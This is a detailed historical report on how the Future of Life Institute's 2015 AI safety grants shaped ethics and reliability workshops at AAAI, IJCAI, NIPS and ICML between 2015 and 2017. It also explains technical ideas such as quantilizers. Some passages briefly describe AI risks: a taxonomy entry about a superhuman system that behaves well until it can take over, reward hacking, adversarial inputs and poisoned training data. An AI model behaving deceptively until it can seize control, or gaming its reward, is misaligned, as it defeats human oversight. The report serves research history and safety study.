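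Little or none of this seems to have been Musk's money. Jaan Tallinn paid for the Puerto Rico conference, the largest item in 2015. FLI thanked Musk and Open Philanthropy for the grant program, and thanked Tallinn and four smaller donors for making its other work possible. The grants also went through a separate account, a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which paid out money on FLI's advice. So FLI's other donors probably paid for the NIPS symposium sponsorship, and FLI could have offered it without the grant program.

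Other organizations also contributed. Conn's announcement, *NIPS Symposium 2015* (2015), calls FLI "a co-sponsor" of the symposium, which implies at least one other. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* (2016) lists the Cambridge center as a co-sponsor of a NIPS workshop in 2016.

FLI's volunteers may have helped workshops more than its sponsorship did. Richard Mallah attended nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops in 2015 while working full-time at a software company, and he helped organize some of them, including the NIPS symposium. FLI's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015) is by another of the symposium's organizers. Volunteers did most of FLI's administration, so their work on workshops barely shows in its accounts. An experienced volunteer who helps find speakers and plan the program could easily be worth more to the organizers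 than a few thousand dollars.

### What the public record leaves out

Neither FLI nor the workshop organizers have published a budget for any workshop at the four conferences. The organizers of the IJCAI ethics workshop thanked FLI for "additional funds", which they used for bursaries, but gave no amount. This money may have come from Wooldridge's grant, an addition to it or FLI's own budget. The 2016 ICML workshop is on both FLI's list of grant-funded workshops and its list of sponsored ones. It may have received both kinds of money, or FLI may have described one payment in two ways.

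FLI's files probably contain the missing details. Applicants who reached the second round had to submit a detailed budget with their full proposal, and grantees later sent in yearly progress reports. The budgets would be especially useful because applicants wrote them by May 17, 2015, before anyone knew who would win. They would show which researchers were already planning a workshop, how much they wanted for it and whether they expected another source to pay the rest.

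## What did grantees do at the AAAI and IJCAI ethics workshops?

AAAI and IJCAI hosted three ethics workshops between February 2016 and February 2017. Grantees and their colleagues filled the afternoon of the first, and a grantee and his team ran the second. No grantee helped organize the third, but three co-wrote papers for it.

The table separates grantees from people with a looser link to a grant. The second group consists of members of a grantee's team, colleagues at a grantee's institute, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who was partly funded through another researcher's project. Ordinary talks and posters do not include the one invited talk in 2017 or the special session for grant projects in 2016.

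| | AAAI-16, Phoenix | IJCAI-16, New York | AAAI-17, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 13, 2016 | July 9, 2016 | February 4, 2017 |
| Organizers (for AAAI-16, editors of the papers) | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Grantees among them | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Members of a grantee's team among them | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary talks and posters | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Of these, by a grantee | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Of these, by someone else with a link to a grant | 3 | 3 | 1 |
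| Extra talks presenting grant projects | 11 | 0 | 0 |

People with some link to a grant gave 31 percent of the ordinary presentations in Phoenix, 45 percent in New York and 40 percent in San Francisco. Phoenix differed from the other two mainly in having the extra session.

### Phoenix, February 2016

Toby Walsh, who had no grant, chaired the workshop, according to Albrecht and colleagues. The computer science bibliography dblp lists seven editors of the proceedings on its page *AAAI Workshop*: Blai Bonet, Sven Koenig, Benjamin Kuipers, Illah Nourbakhsh, Stuart Russell, Moshe Vardi and Walsh. Of the seven, only Russell and Vardi had grants, and Vardi's was for his summit in Washington.

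FLI says it co-organized the event, which fits the list of editors, since FLI's Richard Mallah sat on the organizing committee and put together the afternoon program. FLI's posts called the event the "AI, Ethics, and Safety" workshop, although AAAI's title ended in "Society". FLI's title describes Mallah's afternoon program better than the morning program, which covered a much wider range of topics.

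The morning had seven talks and six posters. Kuipers spoke on humanlike morality for robots, Joanna Bryson on the design of ethical systems, and Miles Brundage on modeling progress in AI. One poster was about using stories to teach human values to machines, and another about using the science fiction story "The Machine Stops" to teach ethics to computer scientists. The proceedings include every contribution except Bryson's and Walsh's.

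Two of the papers have a documented link to grant money. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein*, lists Jessica Taylor's paper among the publications from MIRI's $250,000 grant. Yampolskiy thanked Musk and FLI for part of his funding, which came through a project on paths to superintelligence. Seth Baum led that project with a $100,000 grant, according to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Seth Baum*.

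The link to the grants is weaker for two posters. Nate Soares of MIRI co-wrote one on the goals that many AI systems would have reason to pursue, but it is not on the list of publications from MIRI's grant. Kaj Sotala's poster proposed a definition of human values. According to MIRI's summary, Sotala argued that the usual notion of a preference is inadequate and drew on psychology to describe values as mental representations that encode what the brain finds rewarding. Sotala's grant was for a related project on whether machines can learn concepts as people do (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*).

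Papers were due on October 23, 2015, less than eight weeks after FLI's first payments. The grants may have helped researchers finish these papers, but the ideas probably predated the funding.

### Two papers with grant support

Taylor's paper was about the expected utility maximizer, a standard model of a rational machine that always takes the action with the highest expected score. If the programmers forget to include something they care about in the score, the best-scoring action may badly damage it. In its summary of the paper, MIRI gives the example of a system that is meant to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

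Taylor proposed a "quantilizer" instead. It starts with a probability distribution over actions, γ, which might represent how likely a person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps only the top fraction *q* of the distribution (the top 10 percent if *q* = 0.1), and picks one of those at random, in proportion to γ. Its choices are better than a typical person's by the programmers' measure, but they are still things a person might do.

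This gives a guarantee about costs that the programmers forgot to specify. Discarding the other 90 percent of the distribution makes each remaining action at most ten times as likely as before. In general, the probability of choosing action *a* is at most γ(*a*)/*q*. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under γ.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the trading strategies a person might choose would crash the market. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would choose such a strategy at most one time in 1,000, even if crashes were extremely profitable. If a strategy that crashed the market had the highest expected profit, a maximizer would choose it every time. Taylor also showed that no other way of choosing with the same limit on expected harm achieves higher expected utility.

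Quantilizers may also avoid a problem with systems that only look for a good enough action. Such a system might build a maximizer to do its work, since that is an effective way to get good results. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if people rarely would.

However, the method depends heavily on γ. If people often take dangerous actions, a tenfold increase in the risk may be unacceptable. Taylor found that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the increase in risk multiplies with each choice, so after three separate choices with *q* = 0.1, a harmful sequence could be 1,000 times as likely as under γ.

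Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) is much less mathematical. It sorts the ways an AI system could become dangerous by cause and by whether the danger arose before or after deployment. The examples in the table are his.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Someone builds a weapon or sabotages the software | Hackers change the system's goals |
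| By mistake | Programmers specify the wrong goals | The system misinterprets a command |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips an important bit in the hardware |
| Independently | The system improves itself and begins to pursue its own goals | A superhuman system behaves well until it can take over |

Most work on AI safety was about mistakes in design, but Yampolskiy considered deliberate malice the most important problem. A malicious designer can include any of the other dangers on purpose, and skeptics cannot dismiss the result as an accident that good engineering would prevent. This is a good reason to study malicious use, but it does not show that malice is the most likely cause of harm. Yampolskiy acknowledged that the categories overlap, and it is hard to separate before deployment from after deployment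 when a system keeps improving itself.

Researchers were nevertheless still using the taxonomy years later. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large review of the literature on AI risks, used it as the starting point for its own classification of causes. By then the taxonomy paper had 116 citations, the fifth most of the papers the reviewers had identified. Among the papers from this workshop, it is a clear example of FLI's money contributing, at least a little, to lasting work.

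### The argument over Walsh's talk

Conn (2016), in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*, called Walsh's own talk, "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen", perhaps the most controversial of the day. Walsh defined the singularity as the point when a machine can redesign itself to be more intelligent, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon far exceeds ours. In the paper behind the talk, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI within about 30 or 40 years and doubted only that its intelligence would grow exponentially in this way.

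Walsh gave six arguments:

- A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, so extra speed may not produce extra intelligence.
- Human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum, and there is no special reason for runaway growth to start there.
- Doing a task well is different from improving one's ability to learn. Deep learning had become much better at recognizing speech, for example, but people still had to improve the learning algorithms.
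- Each improvement may be smaller than the last.
- Physical laws, and perhaps other limits on complex systems, may constrain intelligence.
- Some problems are too hard for any computer to solve, however fast it gets.

The fourth argument is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1, the first improvement adds 1/2, and each later one adds half as much as the last. The total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, never reaches 2, so the system could improve itself forever without doubling its intelligence.

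Many in the audience disagreed with Walsh during and after the talk. Max Tegmark got a laugh by pointing out that their positions were compatible, since Walsh was saying a singularity might not happen and the audience was saying it might. Tegmark thought the uncertainty was a good reason to do research and plan ahead. Walsh wanted planning too, though he ended with autonomous weapons and job losses, which do not depend on a singularity.

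Yampolskiy later answered each argument in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), with Walsh's encouragement. He considered the third, about learning to learn, probably the strongest. Against the fourth, about diminishing returns, he pointed out that shrinking improvements can still add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... But this sum grows very slowly, taking more than 12,000 terms to pass 10, so it is a poor model of the exponential growth that Walsh doubted.

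Yampolskiy's better reply was that a more intelligent system might also find more valuable improvements. The disagreement depends largely on how valuable those improvements would be. Growth is exponential if each gain is proportional to the system's current intelligence, but it levels off if the gains shrink quickly enough. Walsh argued mostly from machine learning's progress so far, while Yampolskiy argued mostly from what remained possible. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes Walsh's arguments and several replies, among them Sotala's argument that better mental representations could let a machine think better as well as faster.

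### The grantees' afternoon

After lunch, Tegmark and Mallah were to introduce the grant program and explain how its projects fitted together. The Future of Life Institute's tentative schedule then listed thirteen speakers, all from grant projects. Four days after the event, Conn named eleven: Vincent Conitzer, Fuxin Li, Francesca Rossi, Bas Steunebrink, Manuela Veloso, Brian Ziebart, Jacob Steinhardt, Soares, Paul Christiano, Stefano Ermon and Benjamin Rubinstein.

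Conn described all eleven as grant winners, which is not quite accurate. Soares was not the lead researcher on a grant and evidently stood in for Fallenstein, a colleague at MIRI. Steinhardt's own grant was for a summer school, so he probably spoke in place of Percy Liang, who was also at Stanford and was on the schedule. Russell and Sotala were on the schedule too, but Conn did not name them.

The talks covered technical research that had begun only a few months earlier. Li described how changes invisible to a person can make software misidentify an image. Rubinstein studied how small changes to a face can make a system mistake one person for another. Both problems affected existing software.

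Other projects focused more on future systems. According to summaries the Future of Life Institute published in July 2015, Conitzer planned to build a system that weighs rights, promises and motives as well as consequences when making moral judgments. Christiano wanted a system to make the choices a human operator would have made if involved, since asking a person about every decision would become slow and expensive. Ermon was working on methods of reasoning about probabilities that come with guarantees of accuracy, for use in machines such as self-driving cars.

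Conn's list includes no grantees from law or economics, although FLI had funded projects in both. Most of the speakers were AI researchers, and some would have been in Phoenix anyway for the main conference. Rossi's project, for instance, had a paper there on building ethical principles into systems that help groups make decisions. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* that the paper won a prize for innovative ideas.

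Two accounts of the closing panel list different people. Albrecht and colleagues name Russell, Conitzer, David Parkes, Liang, Ermon and Rubinstein, which matches the schedule. Conn names Rossi, Soares, Thomas Dietterich, Yampolskiy, Ermon, Conitzer and Rubinstein, and her post includes a photograph of the panel with the same names. Her list is more reliable. Five of the seven people on it were grantees, and the other two had links to a grant.

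The panelists and audience discussed how to ensure that designers use AI ethically and that nobody can hack a good system into doing harm. Someone suggested a system that helps voters find the candidate who best serves their needs, but voters would need a way to know that it did not secretly favor one candidate. Judy Goldsmith asked from the audience whether an AI should be able to feel pain, which led to a long discussion of whether anyone could or should create a machine that suffers. Conn thought the panel's ideas would be useful for the next round of grants.

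If this workshop had the usual 25 to 65 participants, the eleven presenters made up between a sixth and nearly half of them, so the afternoon was partly a meeting of FLI's grantees. Without the grants, the afternoon would have needed a different program, but the morning could have gone ahead much as it did.

### New York, July 2016

The workshop at IJCAI-16, *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, was much more closely connected to a single grant. IJCAI's *25th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* lists the workshop's organizers as Paula Boddington, Michael Wooldridge, Christopher Megone and Peter Millican. All except Megone, who worked at Leeds, were on Wooldridge's grant project, according to the University of Oxford. Five of the ten program committee members were also grantees: Conitzer, Rossi, Russell, Bart Selman and Michael Wellman.

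Wooldridge's team had $125,000 to work toward a code of ethics for AI researchers, drawing on the experience of medicine and other sciences. *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge* (Kumar 2016) describes the plan, which covered medical AI, autonomous vehicles and automated trading, with some attention to superintelligence. The organizers' announcement for the workshop mentioned all four topics, and they proposed the workshop after the grant had started, so it very likely grew out of the project. The grants are more likely to have caused this workshop than either of the AAAI workshops.

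The grant supported the research behind Boddington's talk and probably paid for some of her organizing time. The organizers' phrase "additional funds" suggests that FLI's money for bursaries came on top of the original $125,000. They said the bursaries went to people who could not otherwise have attended. This is unusually direct evidence that FLI's money affected who came to the workshop, but it doesn't show whether the workshop would have taken place without that money.

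The program had eleven talks. Wellman and Uday Rajan used automated trading as a case study in regulating autonomous systems. In the University of Oxford's *Abstracts, Ethics for AI Workshop, IJCAI-16, New York*, they predicted that better trading agents would act on their own initiative more widely. They wanted clearer legal and ethical limits, and ways to enforce them.

Rossi asked whether existing methods for modeling preferences could also model ethics. Preferences and ethical theories both rank possible actions, so similar mathematics might work for both. But a moral system also has to judge whether a preference is acceptable, which would require preferences about preferences. Rossi presented these as open research questions.

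Boddington described seven areas where AI raises distinctive problems for a code of ethics, including hype, uncertainty about future technology, and machines that replace human decisions. Soares discussed how a machine might learn what to value from labeled examples, because a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions might still not act on them. Yampolskiy and Federico Pistono wrote a paper about how someone might deliberately create a harmful AI, which continued Yampolskiy's work on malice.

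Some speakers questioned the approach of researchers such as Soares and Yampolskiy. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio worried that public fear of uncontrollable AI could hold back research. They thought the word "autonomy" led people to imagine machines with something like human autonomy and to overlook the humans who design and use them.

Wolfhart Totschnig argued that a future superintelligence would pose the political problem of how people and machines that could harm each other could coexist. He warned that treating it as a technical problem of control could bring about the catastrophe that researchers wanted to prevent. Walsh presented his paper on the singularity again. The organizers therefore used their slot for a real debate, and only five of the eleven talks had a known link to a grant.

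Kumar reports that the journal *Minds and Machines* invited the team to edit a special issue, planned for 2017, on much the same topics. The workshop thus led to further work within the project, whether or not it brought new people into the field.

### San Francisco, February 2017

Walsh chaired the AAAI workshop again in 2017. AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* lists the other organizers as Boddington, Brundage, Bryson, Goldsmith and Kuipers. Of these five, only Boddington was on a grantee's team, and nobody from FLI was on the committee.

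Three grantees co-wrote papers for the workshop. Russell's paper, "The Off Switch," was, judging by its title, about the problem that "Corrigibility" had raised at AAAI-15. Rossi and two colleagues wrote about compact ways to model ethical theories, and Conitzer's team presented frameworks for moral decisions. Yampolskiy co-wrote a fourth paper, on standards for managing AI risk. Conitzer and Russell also joined Matthias Scheutz and Walsh on the closing panel, on aligning machines' values with people's.

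The other six papers included one by Michael and Susan Anderson, who had also been at AAAI-15, and one on why AI practitioners should learn ethics. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California gave an invited talk on using AI for social good. The organizers did not submit a report, so *Reports of the Workshops of the 31st AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Anderson, Barták and colleagues, 2017) reprints a short description from the proceedings. It gives no attendance for this workshop, but again puts the AAAI workshops at 25 to 65 people each.

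Grantees were much less prominent than in Phoenix, even though FLI was due to keep paying the longer grants until August 2018. The full afternoon in 2016 had depended on both the grants and Mallah organizing it. The workshop still filled its day without a special session, and a year later AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery held a full conference on the subject. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists FLI among the conference's six sponsors.

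### Two presidents among the grantees

Dietterich and Rossi were still the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI when FLI announced the awards, and FLI quoted both of them with their titles. Rossi said the program filled a gap in international research funding. Having both presidents among the winners made the program look respectable to other AI researchers, regardless of what the two did with their grants.

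Dietterich also spoke for AAAI. In a statement that the blog Etopia News (2015) published in full, he welcomed the grants and said that many of the recipients were AAAI members and that their work reinforced the association's own goals. He also objected to press coverage that treated intelligence as a single quantity, and argued that ordinary software bugs, not just superintelligence, could make people lose control of a system.

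The day after the Phoenix workshop, Dietterich gave his AAAI presidential address on robust AI. Conn (2016), in *X-risk News of the Week*, reports that he began with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that a computer fails when it meets an error, while a brain tries another approach. Dietterich's FLI grant paid for some of his research on a closely related problem, how a system can act cautiously in situations its designers did not foresee.

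The workshop chairs, not the presidents, decided which workshops the conferences accepted, so the grants are not evidence that FLI influenced those decisions. Dietterich and Rossi had also been involved with FLI since the Puerto Rico conference. Their awards show that FLI had reached the field's leaders by early 2015, before it had paid out any grant money. The awards are also consistent with FLI's reviewers favoring established researchers, but testing that would require knowing who applied and was rejected.

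## What did grantees do at the NIPS and ICML workshops?

At NIPS and ICML, grantees did more organizing than speaking. They helped run a NIPS symposium in December 2015 and then the "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" workshop series, which began at ICML in June 2016. All six organizers of the first workshop in that series had some link to a 2015 grant. This was the closest connection between FLI's money and a workshop at any of the four conferences.

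### The NIPS symposium of 2015

"Algorithms Among Us: The Societal Impacts of Machine Learning" ran from 3 to 9 p.m. on December 10, 2015. Michael Osborne of Oxford, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and Adrian Weller of Cambridge organized it. Only Weller had a grant. According to Conn, Osborne had already organized three NIPS workshops, so the team needed little or no guidance from FLI on getting an event accepted.

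FLI sponsored the symposium, and Richard Mallah helped with it. Two other people from FLI, Viktoriya Krakovna and Ariel Conn, worked on the event and its website, and the organizers thank them in CSER's *NIPS 2015*.

Grantees gave three of the five talks. Thomas Dietterich gave an overview, Erik Brynjolfsson spoke about economics and Ian Kerr about law, and Nick Bostrom and Percy Liang spoke about longer-term problems after dinner. Dietterich was the only grantee on the first two panels, a panel of six on near-term issues and a panel of five on whether and when human-level AI would arrive. The last panel, on research priorities, had eight members, including Dietterich, Bostrom, Liang and Mallah, with Weller as moderator.

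The awards came too late to explain most of these invitations, but Conn's announcement mentions a plan to invite posters from various people, "including the FLI grant awardees". The announcement is dated December 10, but it describes a book by Shanahan as due out in August 2015, so the text must date from the summer. Imperial College's page for the event, *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), has the same description without the sentence about posters, and the final program has no poster session. The organizers may have dropped the plan because projects that started in September had few results to present by December.

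Krakovna described the discussion in her post for the Future of Life Institute. Andrew Ng of Baidu had once compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and he now replaced Mars with Alpha Centauri. He argued that even the best forecasters cannot see more than five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Shanahan replied that, in that case, nobody can rule out human-level AI in twenty years. This is a fair answer to anyone confident that such AI is far off, but it gives no reason to expect it soon. Ng also said that somebody should be working on long-term safety, even if it was not for him.

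Yann LeCun of Facebook compared the path to general AI to crossing mountains in fog, with some peaks in view and an unknown number hidden. Shane Legg of DeepMind recommended research on keeping a system's goals stable, making it interruptible, containing it, and turning thought experiments about advanced AI into formal problems.

The panelists also disagreed about interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why a system makes its decisions. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, and that better methods of applying what a system learns on one task to another would provide this anyway. Liang thought people outside the field would need explanations. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft wanted a clearer definition before drawing any conclusions.

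Nearly 4,000 people attended NIPS that year, almost twice as many as in 2014. FLI had helped present long-term safety to this audience.

### Who organized the ICML workshop of 2016?

"Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" took place in New York on June 23, 2016. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists its organizers as Jacob Steinhardt and Liang of Stanford, Dietterich of Oregon State, Weller, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. The first four were grantees. MIRI's grant was in Benja Fallenstein's name, but the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) includes work by Critch and Taylor among the grant's publications.

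The grants varied in how closely they fit the workshop. Steinhardt's was for the summer program for high school students. Weller's was for a one-year study of "self-policing" AI, in which some agents would watch others and report unusual behavior, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Adrian Weller*. Dietterich's research on acting cautiously in unforeseen situations was much closer to the workshop's subject.

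Of the grants, Percy Liang's was the closest to the ICML workshop. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, gives the amount as $255,160 and reproduces the project's abstract, where Liang wrote that learning algorithms in critical systems must "behave predictably in the wild". The project had three parts: making systems robust to changes in context, learning the process behind the data as well as the right outputs, and detecting failures while a system is running. Two of the three reappear in the workshop, as does the phrase "in the wild". Liang wrote the proposal in the spring of 2015 and the ICML call closed in February 2016, so the workshop very likely grew out of ideas in the grant application.

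Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says that its grant to FLI supported the workshop and that the event seems to have been good for building the field. This confirms that grant money reached the workshop, and no one has published similar confirmation for most of the others. Open Philanthropy's opinion of the results deserves less weight because it had helped pay for the grants, Steinhardt was one of its technical advisors (as it disclosed), and it gave no details of what the workshop had achieved.

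### Robustness, adaptation and monitoring

In the call for papers, *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) set out three themes and the problem behind them. A machine learning system can do well in every test and still fail in use because the world has changed or someone is trying to fool it. The organizers were particularly interested in very unfamiliar inputs and in cases where failure would have serious consequences, such as driving and surgery.

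Robustness means continuing to work when the inputs are new or hostile. Most training methods choose the system with the lowest average error on the training data. In the grant project, Liang planned to use a minimax method instead, which looks for the system whose worst result is least bad across a whole family of possible conditions:

choose θ to minimize the largest value of E_Q[loss(θ)] over all conditions Q in the family.

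θ stands for the system's settings, and E_Q[loss(θ)] is its average loss under conditions Q. Suppose 5 percent of the training data for a car's vision system was recorded in fog.

| | Error in clear weather | Error in fog | Average error | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1% | 30% | 2.45% | 30% |
| System B | 3% | 5% | 3.1% | 5% |

Ordinary training selects A, which has the lower average error. If the family includes a day of solid fog, the minimax method selects B, which has a higher error rate on clear days. The method protects only against conditions that somebody included in the family.

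Adaptation covers larger changes. If the car's training data contains no snow, giving more weight to the difficult examples doesn't help it drive in snow. The car has to detect that its surroundings are unfamiliar and then do something sensible, such as slowing down or handing control to a person. The organizers gave the example of an extreme case where the training data and the conditions of use do not overlap at all.

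Monitoring means giving people a way to judge whether a system still works after it goes into use. This is hard because the data a system handles in use doesn't come with the correct answers. Steinhardt and Liang addressed this problem in a paper for the main NIPS conference in 2016 by estimating a system's error rate from unlabeled data. FLI lists the paper among the publications from Liang's grant.

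A simplified case shows how such an estimate is possible. Three systems answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each is right more often than not, equally accurate on both kinds of question, and makes its mistakes independently of the others. If systems 1 and 2 have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*p*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂), which rearranges to 2*p*₁₂ − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1).

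Each pair of systems gives one such equation, and three equations are enough to find three accuracies. Suppose systems 1 and 2 agree on 82 percent of questions, and each agrees with system 3 on 74 percent. Solving the equations gives an accuracy of 90 percent for the first two and 80 percent for the third, without anyone looking up the correct answers. The weak point is the assumption that the systems make their errors independently. If fog misleads all three in the same way, they will agree and look far more accurate than they are.

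According to the organizers' summary, which Kumar includes in the pages on both Liang and Weller, participants discussed how to estimate cause and effect from medical records, how to defend classifiers against attacks on their training or test data, how to train systems to avoid risk, and how to guarantee that a learned strategy obeys formal rules. They also discussed engineering practices, such as having a "red team" tamper with the data to find weaknesses. Liang thought that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions. As an organizer he was probably a little partial, but the workshop did return at the next two conferences.

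### The series at NIPS 2016 and ICML 2017

The second workshop was one of 28 on the NIPS program in Barcelona on December 9, 2016. Steinhardt, Liang and Weller stayed on as organizers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student of Stuart Russell's at Berkeley, and David Duvenaud of Toronto replaced Dietterich and the two MIRI researchers.

In the call for that workshop, also titled *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) thanked three sponsors: Open Philanthropy, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a new research center in Cambridge. FLI was not among them. Open Philanthropy now supported the series directly, so the organizers no longer depended on FLI for outside money.

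The schedule in NIPS (2016), the conference's workshop book, lists twelve talks, and none of the named speakers was a grantee. A member of Brian Ziebart's team probably gave the talk on classifiers that still work when the mix of inputs changes, since FLI lists an A. Liu as co-author of a paper from Ziebart's grant on almost the same problem. Grantees chose the program in Barcelona but gave most of the time to other people, unlike at the grantees' afternoon in Phoenix ten months earlier.

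Some of those people worked on deliberate attacks. Ian Goodfellow spoke about inputs designed to fool a classifier and how to train against them. Yishay Mansour treated the problem as a game in which an adversary corrupts the data in one of a fixed list of ways and a predictor tries to recover the truth. Others came from software engineering or aviation and spoke about a scorecard for testing machine learning products, a debugging tool, and the AI in a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Anca Dragan of Berkeley came closest to FLI's long-term concerns with a talk on learning reliable objectives.

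CSER reports 29 papers "in AI safety" and says that workshops like this one embed safety in the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. The program supports the claim about publishing well enough. The claim about embedding safety is harder to assess, because it is hard to tell whether someone presenting a debugging tool thought of it as AI safety, or had even been asked to. As a sponsor, CSER had some reason to use the broader label.

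The third workshop was at ICML on August 11, 2017. Weller sent the final call for papers, Weller (2017), *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning*, on behalf of himself, Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli of Berkeley. They asked for papers of up to four pages and set two deadlines so that people who had to arrange travel could get an early answer. They did not mention any sponsor in the call.

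### The interpretability workshop at NIPS 2016

The NIPS workshop that FLI did sponsor in December 2016 was "Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems", held on the same day as the reliability workshop. FLI says it also co-organized the event, but NIPS lists only Andrew Wilson, Been Kim and William Herlands as organizers. None of those organizers or the speakers on the schedule were grantees.

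Finale Doshi-Velez, who had been on the near-term panel at the 2015 symposium, took up the complaint Dwork had made there. In a talk based on joint work with Kim, Doshi-Velez argued that asking for "interpretability" is as vague as asking for good predictions, and that researchers should say what they need interpretability for and then test whether a method meets that need.

Rich Caruana gave an example from medicine, where hospitals had avoided using complex models to predict the risk from pneumonia because the data contained misleading patterns. Caruana's method predicts about as well as many complex models, but doctors can see the effect of each factor and remove the ones that make no sense.

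FLI calls this an AI safety workshop. The organizers described their aim mainly as learning more from data, gave predicting crime as their example, and did not mention long-term risk in their abstract. That June, Kim had also helped run an ICML workshop on human interpretability that is not on FLI's list of sponsored events. Interpretability research had its own organizers and audience, and FLI's sponsorship looks like support for a useful subject related to AI safety.

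### Value alignment at NIPS 2017

Two events on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, took place in Long Beach in December 2017. One was an official NIPS workshop on December 9, and the other was an FLI meeting that began with a dinner that evening and ran through the next day.

NeurIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* lists Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, Dragan and David Krueger as the official workshop's organizers. The first three had run the reliability workshop at NIPS a year earlier, so this was in effect its successor. Steinhardt was the only grantee among the five. Another grantee, Owain Evans, gave a talk, *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* (2017). The workshop's page lists no sponsor, and there is no public evidence that FLI or a 2015 grant paid for any of the workshop.

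The FLI meeting was for a different audience. Perry (2017), in *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop*, complained that mostly technical researchers had taken part in the conversation so far. FLI wanted philosophers, lawyers and social scientists to join in discussing whose values a machine should follow and who gets to decide. Grantees Bostrom, Francesca Rossi, Wendell Wallach and Joshua Greene gave four of the fifteen short talks. Hadfield-Menell also spoke, a day after the official workshop, and the meeting's place and date made it easy for others to attend both.

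Perry does not say who paid. Max Tegmark gave the welcome with Craig Calhoun, then president of the Berggruen Institute, and John Hepburn of CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. This suggests that the Berggruen Institute and CIFAR were co-hosts and may have shared the cost.

FLI's own share cannot have been large. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) puts the year's spending at $2 million. At most 6 percent of that, or $120,000, went to conferences and workshops, mainly the Asilomar conference in January. On the same assumption as for 2015 and 2016, less than $60,000 was left for all the year's other events combined, which would cover a dinner and a day of meetings.

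### Did the money change the subject?

The calls for papers give some idea of how the series developed. The table includes the official 2017 workshop because it had mostly the same organizers.

| Workshop | Grantees among organizers | Sponsors named | Main themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, June 2016 | 4 of 6 | none | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring |
| NIPS, December 2016 | 3 of 5 | Open Philanthropy, CSER, Leverhulme Centre | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring |
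| ICML, August 2017 | 2 of 4 | none | Robustness, awareness, adaptation |
| NIPS, December 2017 | 1 of 5 | none | Learning what people want, reliable systems, limited knowledge and rationality |

In the first call, the organizers wrote that they wanted AI systems to be "robust and beneficial in the long run". "Robust and beneficial" was FLI's phrase, from its open letter of January 2015, and it does not appear in any of the three later calls.

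The dates fit two explanations. The organizers may have used the funder's language while it was paying and dropped it afterwards. Or the phrase may have come from MIRI, which was using it for its series of talks in Berkeley that spring, and disappeared because Critch and Taylor left the organizing team at that point.

After the organizers dropped FLI's wording, the workshops' themes moved closer to FLI's long-term concerns. For NIPS 2016 the organizers added value learning, and asked how to deploy autonomous systems on a scale "where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible". For ICML 2017 they added questions on value alignment and on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Steinhardt co-wrote in 2016, had covered reward hacking. Value learning had been one of five topics within reliability,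 but by the end of 2017 reliability was one of three topics within value alignment.

Other workshops already covered most of what participants discussed at the first workshop. ICML 2016 also had workshops on anomaly detection, human interpretability and differential privacy, a method of protecting the people in a data set. The anomaly workshop's page, *Ask the Panel*, lists Dietterich as an invited speaker. On the day of the reliability workshop, Liang also helped organize a workshop on optimization and was an invited speaker at the interpretability workshop. His talk there included research from the FLI grant that would have suited the reliability workshop just as well. The research was on a system that answers only when it can guarantee, under certain assumptions, that it is right.

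Other grantees also presented their work at existing workshops. Evans and two colleagues presented a paper on learning people's preferences from their imperfect choices at a NIPS 2015 workshop on bounded optimality, the study of how to act well with limited computing power. Two more papers from projects Evans led went to NIPS workshops in 2016, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*.

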